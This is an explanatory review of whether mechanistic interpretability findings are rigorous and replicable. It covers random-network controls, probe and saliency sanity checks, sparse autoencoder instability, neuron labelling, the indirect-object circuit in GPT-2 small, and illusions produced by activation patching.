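# Are mechanistic interpretability results rigorous and replicable?

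## What the field claims and how a claim can be wrong

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network computes its answers, by finding meaningful parts inside the network and the connections between them. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training tunes them on examples until the outputs are good. Engineers design the training, but nobody writes the procedure that the finished network follows, and in almost all cases nobody knows it. The researcher Chris Olah coined the field's name in 2020 (Saphra and Wiegreffe, *Mechanistic?*, 2024). Researchers at the AI company Anthropic soon compared the work to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program.

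*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: taking the network apart, proposing what each part does, and checking the proposal. Disputes about rigour are mostly about the third step. It is easy to produce a wrong explanation that looks right, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites recent calls for claims that other people can falsify and reproduce.

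### What a mechanistic claim looks like

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every neuron (a single unit in one of the network's layers) produces a number called its activation. The simplest mechanistic claim is about one neuron, such as "this neuron detects the word *blue*", an example from Barez and colleagues. For this claim to be true, the activation has to be large whenever the token is "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and raising or lowering the activation has to shift the model's output towards or away from blue things. A page of sentences on which the neuron activates strongly supports only the claim that its activation correlates with the word.

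Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. A feature is a property of the input that the network supposedly represents, often as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a fixed combination of many neurons. Superposition remains a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

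The next kind of claim is about features, such as "this direction encodes refusal." Researchers look for such directions with two main tools. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a chosen property off the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary of features. It learns the dictionary too, so researchers don't have to choose a property beforehand. Researchers have found a direction they can use to steer a model towards or away from refusing requests. This is good evidence that the direction matters, but weaker evidence that it is the only refusal direction, because the model may represent refusal in several places.

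The most ambitious claims are that several parts of a network together carry out one task, such as continuing a repeated pattern. Researchers call such a subset of the network's parts and connections a circuit. The standard example involves attention heads, components that move information between tokens. Given the sequence ABABA, a model predicts B because some heads find an earlier A while others attend to whatever followed it.

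Researchers test a circuit by interfering with it. Ablation removes a part's contribution by setting it to zero, to an average, or to its value on another input. Activation patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. The usual score, faithfulness, is meant to capture how closely the explanation matches the model's computation. In practice, it measures how much of the behaviour the named parts reproduce alone. Even a well-tested circuit can be incomplete. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that, on the strictest definition, an account of the ABABA case would also have to cover how the model recognises the repetition and how it gets from the attended token to the prediction.

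### True, repeatable, useful

Arguments about rigour tend to conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether a finding is true of the model, whether others get the same result when they repeat the work, and whether the finding is useful.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps also match. A case described by Sharkey and colleagues shows the difference. A small network learned to do modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, using a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect. A person would add and carry, and an explanation that described the network as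 doing the same would have predicted the right answers but been false.

Exact repetition is easy, since the same weights and the same input always give the same numbers. But people want a replication to show that the finding also holds with a different sample of text, a different random seed, another team's choices, and perhaps a freshly trained copy of the model. A finding can pass all these tests and still be false, because a flawed method will produce the same error every time.

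Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal. This is sensible for engineers, but it lets a practical success count as understanding even if the explanation behind it is wrong. For example, a direction can steer a model even if the model doesn't ordinarily rely on it. Conversely, Barez and colleagues warn that a mechanism can pass its causal tests without giving reliable control over the behaviour.

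### The dead salmon and four kinds of failure

In 2009 the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain that significantly predicted the emotional scenes. The analysis tested each small cube of the scan separately without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 10,000 tests would produce about 500 positive results by chance.

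Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem. In place of the salmon, they use a network with random weights as a control. This network has learned nothing, so any learned mechanism that an analysis reports in it is an artefact. They ran 300 film-review sentences through BERT, an older language model, with its weights randomised, and looked for components that correlated with whether a review was positive. Without a correction, a number of components showed significant correlations, and a simple probe did better than chance. Such results are examples of interpretability illusions, which are explanations that pass the usual checks without describing the model's actual computation.

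A standard correction would clear away the BERT correlations, as the paper concedes, and so its main contribution is to sort out the harder cases. Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation *e* as a simplified stand-in for the network, one that ought to answer questions about the network correctly (for example, what comes out with this neuron at zero?). Its error is

*L(e)* = the average, over questions *q*, of *D*(the network's answer to *q*, the answer *e* gives to *q*),

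where *D* measures how far apart two answers are. The investigator chooses the questions, the measure and the kinds of explanation to allow. A claim can then fail in four ways.

Estimation error comes from noise, or from failing to account for it. The salmon is an example. So is a neuron that researchers label "blue" based on fifty sentences but would have labeled differently based on a different fifty. More data, more random seeds and proper statistical corrections remove most of this error.

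Poor fit, which the paper calls misspecification, means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind has a high error. Suppose a network arranges the days of the week in a circle. An investigator who allows only single directions will still find a best one, but any single direction makes some of the days hard to tell apart. The remedy is to report the remaining error along with the best explanation.

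Several explanations can also fit the evidence equally well, which statisticians call a failure of identifiability. Méloux and colleagues give a toy network with an input X that is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Either part alone reproduces the behaviour perfectly when the other is switched off, so "A computes it", "B computes it" and "both do" all get a perfect faithfulness score. Preferring the smallest circuit does not settle which explanation is right, because A and B are interchangeable.

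A better experiment can distinguish the explanations. Forcing A to 1 while X is 0 makes the network output 1, but the explanation that names only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that names only A, so only the one that names both is left. It is easy to see which experiment to run in a network this small, but nobody knows in advance for a large one. The paper cites earlier work that found many incompatible circuits for one behaviour.

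The remaining failure is measuring something other than what the claim is about. Typically, a probe reads a property off the activations, and researchers report this as evidence that the network computes the property. Méloux and colleagues trained probes for parts of speech on each layer of BERT, then on 100 copies with random weights. The trained model looked impressive compared with always guessing the most common tag, but only its middle layers stood out from the random copies, because much of the information is already in the word representations at the input and remains after passing through random layers. For film-review sentiment, no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, though the later layers were trending upwards.

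Some results hold up against the control. In Pythia-160m, a language model, the final layers represented the locations of places clearly better than randomised layers did. The models tested are small by the standards of 2026, and the results are better evidence about the baseline than about what language models know. But comparing the method with pure guessing made it look better than it was.

Méloux and colleagues consider non-identifiability the deepest of the four, because better statistics alone cannot fix it. The toy network proves only that it can happen, and how often it happens in real models is an empirical question. Some researchers would answer that each failure is specific to one method and that better methods will fix it. Méloux and colleagues reply that most of the fixes so far, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's complexity, are statistical and were introduced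 one method at a time. That seems right, and the history supports it. They also exempt exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. This is fair as long as the write-up makes clear which kind of work it is.

### Saliency, attention and probes

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised a trained network's weights layer by layer, starting from the output end. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. Maps from plain gradients changed, as they should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomised. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network at all, so a map can look convincing and contain nothing about the model. Some other methods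 fell in between, with the outline of a bird still visible after the map's signed values had stopped correlating with the originals.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that when an image contains a single handwritten digit on a blank background, a random network may also highlight the digit, which is the right answer. So they built tasks in which trained and random networks ought to differ. In one, each image paired two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now passed, with maps that highlighted the correct object. Yona and Greenfeld kept the principle that a method must depend on the model, but added that a random-network control is informative only where learning should have made a difference.

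The dispute over attention was about what counts as an explanation. Attention weights record how heavily a model draws on each word, and researchers had presented them as reasons for its predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that in recurrent networks, an older design, the weights agreed only modestly with other measures of importance, with a rank correlation of about 0.37 on film reviews, where 1 is perfect agreement. They could also swap in very different weights without changing the prediction. In one negative review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the substitutes emphasized "was", but the model's output was 0.01 both times.

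In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but disputed their test of swapping in different attention weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights one review at a time, with the rest of the model frozen, so they had never shown that a trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention offers *an* explanation, which the existence of others does not refute. They also added missing baselines. On a news-topic task, equal weights on every word did almost as well as learned ones (F1 accuracy scores of 0.960 and 0.964), so changing the weights on that task proves nothing. They retrained the model with eight random seeds to measure how much attention varies between training runs. Finally, they trained whole models to attend differently and fed the resulting weights to a simpler classifier.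 On film reviews, the classifier scored 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. On a medical task, it scored the same with both.

Neither side clearly won the debate over whether attention indicates importance. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, concluded that attention predicts importance only noisily and is not a fail-safe guide. The practical lesson was to intervene on the model, and *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) gives the weak link between attention and importance as a direct reason for ablation.

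Probes raised a different worry, that a powerful enough classifier can learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe on a control task, in which each word gets an arbitrary label that stays the same every time the word occurs. The labels are unrelated to the language, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is the gap between its scores on the real task and the control task. On parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

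Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probes need controls but objected to giving each word a fixed label, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure of how compactly the probe can encode the labels. The basic idea is still in use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states would work when patched, and shuffled the labels among states at the same position in the reasoning chain to check whether the probes were reading only position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat that control. Even so, a selective probe shows only that information is present, not whether the model uses it.

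Researchers had settled, or at least thoroughly argued over, much of this before most mechanistic work on language models began. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace a split between two communities. Language-processing researchers had their own interpretability workshop from 2018. Members of the mechanistic community often came from outside that field, and many joined out of concern about existential risk from AI. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers. The reading lists in their tutorials often started with work from 2021 or 2022, after the arguments over attention and probes.

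Wiegreffe co-wrote the reply on attention, so she took part in the debates this history covers, but the account is not one-sided. It says that mechanistic researchers more often backed up their readings of attention with causal tests, and that Olah chose the word "mechanistic" to distinguish circuits from saliency maps, which were already distrusted. It also says that the newer field is repeating old debates about correlation and causation, and that many criticisms of probes also apply to sparse autoencoders. By 2025 researchers had repeated the random-weights test on sparse autoencoders and again found apparently interpretable features in random networks.

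## Do neurons and features mean what their labels say?

Researchers usually label a neuron by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and recording what those inputs have in common as the neuron's meaning. An easy way to test the label is to repeat the procedure after changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the collection of text. If the label changes, it depends on that choice as well as on the neuron.

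### One neuron, several labels

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran this test at Google in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They fed BERT 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, a question-answering dataset drawn from Wikipedia, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT's final layer summarises a sentence as 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as a neuron.

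On the Quora questions, neuron 221 looks like a neuron for song titles, because the sentences that activated it most strongly asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others. On the question-answering data, the top sentences had a date at the beginning, including one about a football stadium and one about an RAF pilot. In the novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

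Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. For neurons, both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets, against 14% for random sentences, so most of the patterns were real. But the patterns depended on the collection, as they did for neuron 221, and neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Annotators found patterns about as often for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 neurons (82% of sets). If almost any direction can be given a tidy label, having one is weak evidence that the network uses that direction for anything.

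Bolukbasi and colleagues mainly blame the data and the geometry of BERT's activations. Each collection covers a narrow range of English and occupies its own region of the activation space, so a simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's collection from its 768 activation values. The top sentences in a given direction therefore come from a different region for each collection. Within any region, neighbouring sentences resemble each other, so the top ten tend to share a topic even if the direction has nothing to do with it. They also mention annotator error. One annotator reported an average of 0.56 patterns per direction, and another reported 1.6.

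"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" distinguishes three ways in which a model might represent a concept. A global concept has a direction along which the concept becomes more common, whatever sentence you start from. A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but it works only in the region where one dataset's sentences lie. A local concept is a cluster of sentences with no such direction. Sentences about mathematics, for instance, may sit close together even though there is no direction along which sentences become more mathematical. The ten sentences that activate a neuron most strongly look much the same in all three cases, and people who write labels tend to assume the concept is global.

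Some relationships between neurons and words hold across different collections of text. For each pair of a neuron and a common word, Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose through five bands. It did for 23% to 30% of pairs within a single collection, and for 1.9% of pairs in all four collections. Chance alone would produce 1.7% in one collection and almost none in all four. The relationships that held in all four are therefore not explained by chance, but they make up only about one in fourteen of those found in a single collection.

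The study covers only BERT, an older model, and its "neurons" are the numbers in BERT's summary of a sentence. Later disputes are mostly about the hidden units in a network's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. The finding may not hold for those units, but the advice to check a label on several collections of text still applies.

### Labels that score well on random networks

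A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many to label by hand, so researchers use language models to write the descriptions and score them. In the original method, published by OpenAI in 2023, a model uses a description to predict the feature's activations, and the description's score is based on how well the predictions correlate with the real activations. Tests that need less compute have since become common. In "detection", a judge model reads the description and picks out the passages that activate the feature. In "fuzzing", the judge sees passages with some words highlighted and decides whether those words activated the feature. A typical score is the probability that the judge ranks a randomly chosen correct example above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

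Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested these scores with the same kind of control that saliency maps had failed. They trained SAEs on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers with the same mean and variance. Then they scored descriptions of 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained network and the random copies overlapped. The scores did fall, to little better than chance, when they replaced every token's representation with fresh noise each time the token appeared.

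A random network passes because it still processes the same word similarly each time, and an SAE can detect this consistency. In one random copy, a feature responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The automated description wrongly identified it as a feature for nouns that refer to people or entities with authority over something, though many single-word features are easy to describe correctly.

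This undermines the average description score as evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned. It doesn't show that SAEs find nothing in trained networks, and Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim it does. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those in the random copies still responded to only one or a few. Only the trained models had features that both responded to varied tokens and were well described. The gap between trained and random scores was also wider in the smallest models, and earlier work on one-layer networks had found that the scores did distinguish trained networks from random ones.

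Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the network unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, SAEs with components fixed at random values, or held close to them, scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. This is slightly weaker evidence against SAEs than the scores suggest, because the rest of each SAE still learned, and the loosest version let every feature's direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start, which leaves room for a good deal of learning. Still, 0.03 is a small gain from learning the directions freely, which is supposed to be the point of the method.

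### Training the autoencoder again

In symbols, an SAE rewrites a list of activations **x** as

**x** ≈ *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + … + *z*ₘ**d**ₘ,

where **d**ⱼ is the direction of feature *j* and *z*ⱼ is how active the feature is. The hope is that the **d**'s are the network's own features. In that case a second training run ought to arrive at the same ones.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same network with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. Because features come out in no particular order, they used an algorithm to pair each feature in one SAE with a partner in the other so that the total similarity was as high as possible. They measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions point the same way and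 0 if they are perpendicular. They did the pairing twice, once with the directions that switch features on and once with the directions that features add to the SAE's output. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time.

In Pythia-160M, 42% of about 32,000 features were shared between two runs, compared with 30% of 131,000 features in the larger Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features still had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, with a detection score of 0.865, but its closest match in the other run was unrelated.

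The percentages depend on how the SAEs are designed and trained. Older SAEs, which penalise the total size of the *z*'s, were more stable, and earlier studies of smaller SAEs on GPT-2 found more than 90% of features shared. Longer training raised the overlap, and larger dictionaries lowered it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction quality was already close to the reference's after 5 million, so an SAE can reconstruct activations well long before its features stabilise.

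Ghosh and colleagues cite work that supports a milder reading of the instability. It found that the features that change between runs contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in subspaces that do recur. On this reading, separate runs find the same few dimensions but divide them differently. The changing features are then more than noise, but they are still not identifiable, and a label attached to one describes only one of several ways to divide the space. It is fairer to treat this as evidence against a definitive list of features than against every feature on the list. Features that recurred in more of Paulo and Belrose's runs also tended to have better descriptions, so it is sensible to check whether a feature recurs before naming it.

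The list of features also changes with the size of the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. Of the 1,536 features in the second smallest, 657 had no close match in the smallest. Adding features like these to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, so small dictionaries are incomplete.

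Large SAEs have a different problem, which is that they can merge features the network represents separately. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn these six features and use two for each object, such as "blue" and "square". A larger SAE can learn all nine combinations and use only one for each object, such as "blue square". Training rewards an SAE for using few features at a time, so the larger one tends to learn the combinations. To look for such compounds, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a large first one. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E, among others. When they gave a language model descriptions of the parts of a feature, it picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

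The pieces explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so this result does not show that "Einstein" is nothing more than the list above. The study also covered only two language models and no very large SAEs. Leask and colleagues still treat SAEs as a useful tool, but they recommend choosing a dictionary size that suits the task instead of looking for a single size that shows the network's true units.

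Features can also fail to activate on inputs that fit their labels. For example, a "starts with L" feature may not activate on the word "lion" because a separate "lion" feature has taken over that case, which researchers call feature absorption. SAEs also always leave some of the activations unexplained. In tests by Korznikov and colleagues, trained SAEs captured about 85% of the variance. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a single layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction usually left a model predicting text no better than one trained with under a tenth of the computing power.

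### The car, the dogs and the return to neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs because they believed that individual neurons responded to too many unrelated things to be interpretable, and much of that belief came from a few famous examples in image models. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper criticized the field for relying on hand-picked examples, including those in *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper by Olah, Nick Cammarata and others that introduced the study of circuits. A large network contains an enormous number of possible subnetworks. Casper argued that the paper presented a few that looked coherent and offered an explanation for each, without correcting for the number of hypotheses the researchers could have tried. The same omission made a dead salmon appear to respond to emotions in a brain scan. Casper still thought the circuits were good hypotheses, and he praised later work on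 curve detectors as thorough.

*Zoom In* also contained the standard example of superposition. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. Olah and Cammarata inferred that the network stored "car" as a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata withdrew that interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) because, he reports, no later neurons do this. He adds that he never saw another such circuit and knows of no other in print.

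This fault differs slightly from the cherry-picking Casper described, because the researchers had only one superposition circuit. But his general point holds up fairly well, since an influential idea relied for six years on a single example that one of its discoverers now says they misread. The retraction doesn't refute superposition in general. Anthropic researchers showed in 2022 that it can arise in small artificial networks, and that result doesn't depend on the car and dog example.

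Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main function. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. For comparison, he cites a 2023 OpenAI project that he started, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

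The jump from 1.7% to 90% reflects newer models, better tools and a different idea of what counts as one job. Cammarata argues that neurons grow offshoots, as when a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". That is a reasonable explanation of that neuron, but it also makes it easier to see two uses as related, and people differ in how readily they see connections, as the BERT annotators showed. Cammarata concedes that the percentage depends on the thresholds, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis. He also works for Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability products and services and would benefit if neural networks were easy to interpret.

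The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) says other researchers quickly objected to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how top models work inside, and complained that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall state of the field.

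These objections came before most of the measurements. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which routes each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one role that mattered far more than the others.

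AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using these descriptions, a judge model could tell text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is weak evidence on its own, because random text is easy to rule out and the random networks of Heap and colleagues had done well on similar tests. Simulation is a harder test. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and filled in the activations that its description predicted. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitute could have repaired, for strong activations (roughly the top and bottom 3%). The agents also wrote new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be hard to do with a label that only fitted one corpus. It is therefore no longer fair to call this model's neuron labels hunches, although Tigges and colleagues agree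 that some of its neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

There is also support from outside Goodfire. Months before the essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had found MLP neurons to be as sparse a basis for describing a model as SAE features. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a short pseudonymous follow-up by inneratom-ai (2026) with preliminary results, is less encouraging. It reports how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token under the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which would be a lot to read even if every label were right. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested also looks less sparse once the count includes an always-active expert that they had left untouched. None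 of this tests whether the labels are right, and inneratom-ai plan a separate labelling study to check the 90% figure.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, Anthropic) suggests that many labels go wrong because they describe what activates a neuron rather than what it adds to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap looked at both. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on inputs that look unrelated, but its output is simple. It promotes the word "John", both in prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

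In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't show whether a neuron contributes unrelated concepts on different occasions. A companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), reports that neurons chosen by their descriptions and outputs generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of these neurons were related to the fact, so their labels were informative, but no single label explained the answer.

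## Do interventions show how a model computes?

Most labels rest on correlations, so researchers also change a part's activation and see what happens to the output. But changing the activation can affect the output even if the part plays no role in the model's ordinary computation.

### The indirect object circuit

The standard example comes from GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification, or IOI. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token, and GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of such sentences. Researchers usually measure performance by the gap between the two logits, called the logit difference. The average gap is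 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the other.

Activation patching on this task works as follows:

1. Run the model on the sentence about Mary and John and note the logit difference.
2. Run it on a sentence with the same structure but three unrelated names (Gary, Nora and Naomi, say) and save the activations.
3. Run the first sentence again, but replace one attention head's activation with the saved one.
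4. Measure how far the logit difference falls.

A large fall means the head was carrying information about which name occurs twice. Intervening on a head that handles only grammar has little effect, because the grammar is the same in both sentences.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used a finer version called path patching, which changes only what a head sends to chosen later components. Working backwards from the output, they found three "name mover" heads that attend to Mary and copy the name. Four "S-inhibition" heads steer the name movers away from John, and earlier heads detect that John has already appeared. The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups.

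To score the circuit, they replaced the activations of all the other heads with their averages over the three-name sentences. The logit difference fell by 0.46, which gave the circuit a faithfulness score of 87%, the share of the original difference that remained. They left the MLP blocks running, and the model cannot do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, so the 87% describes only the attention heads.

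The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model detects which name is repeated, then repeating Mary as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence like "Mary had a good day", the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence was about John. They concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit. Still, a wrong account could easily have failed this test.

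The circuit did worse on a test of completeness. If it contains everything the model uses, the two should still perform similarly after the same heads are removed from both. They did when the heads removed were random sets or whole groups, but a search for sets that would make the two differ found some with a gap of 3.09, most of the original logit difference. A simpler circuit that left out two of the seven groups was about as faithful as the full one, so a good faithfulness score is weak evidence that a circuit is complete.

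### Backup heads

One of those two groups, the backup name movers, was a surprise. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The researchers selected the eight most influential of these heads as the backup name movers. Anyone who looked only at the output after the knockout would have concluded that the original name movers hardly mattered.

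In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind described similar self-repair in other language models and called it the Hydra effect. Wang and colleagues had guessed that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but the DeepMind team also found it in models trained without dropout. Because other parts of a model can compensate for an ablated one, a small effect from an ablation is poor evidence that the part is unimportant.

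### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Patching can also make a part look important when it isn't. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole component. Suppose **a** and **b** are the activations on two inputs, and **v** is a direction of length one. Patching from the first input into the second gives

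**b** + (*p*ₐ − *p*ᵦ)**v**,

where *p*ₐ and *p*ᵦ are the amounts of **a** and **b** that lie along **v**.

Researchers often find **v** with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching it changes the output in the intended way. DAS is part of a wider approach called causal abstraction, in which researchers write down a simple algorithm, match its variables to parts of the model, and check whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the outputs agree.

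Makelov and colleagues describe a toy network that takes a number *x*, computes three hidden values (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs 0·*h*₁ + 2·*h*₂ + 1·*h*₃. The output always equals *x*, and it comes entirely from the third hidden unit, because the first has an output weight of 0 and the second always has the value 0.

Suppose we now patch from *x* = 3 into *x* = 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2, a direction that doesn't involve the third unit. The hidden values are (3, 0, 3) at *x* = 3 and (1, 0, 1) at *x* = 1, so their components along the direction are 3/√2 and 1/√2. The difference is √2, and multiplying it by the direction gives (1, 1, 0). The patch adds this to the hidden values at *x* = 1, which become (2, 1, 1), and the output is 0·2 + 2·1 + 1·1 = 3.

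This happens because the patch reads the difference between the inputs off the first unit, which does not affect the output, and writes it into the second, which is normally inactive. Although the direction does not carry *x* through the network, the result is exactly what we would see if it did. Patching either unit alone leaves the output at 1.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to search for a direction that encodes whether the repeated name comes first or second, in an MLP block that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little. Patching the best direction cut the logit difference by 46.7%. Part of that direction has no effect on the MLP's output, and with this part removed the cut was only 13.5%. Patching the whole MLP activation raised the logit difference by 8%, so the model favored the right name slightly more.

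For comparison, they ran DAS on the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Patching the direction it found cut the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to reverse the model's preference on average. The cut was 127.5% when they removed the ignored part of the direction, and 123.6% when they patched the whole activation. So DAS can find a direction that the model uses, but a successful patch isn't enough to show that it has.

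In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had developed DAS, objected to calling this an illusion. They regard such cases as ordinary distributed representations. Activations naturally vary in directions that later components ignore, so a good explanation may include some of that variation.

Wu and colleagues also argued that the test rejects good explanations, but their example depends on a scaling error. In the toy network, the right direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculated that patching from input 3 into input 1 along this direction gives an output of 1.4 instead of 3, only 20% of the intended change. But the patching formula requires a direction of length one, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. Rescaling it to length one gives hidden values of (1,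 0.8, 1.4) and an output of 3, so the right direction passes the test. Wu and colleagues wrongly stated that rescaling would make the problem worse.

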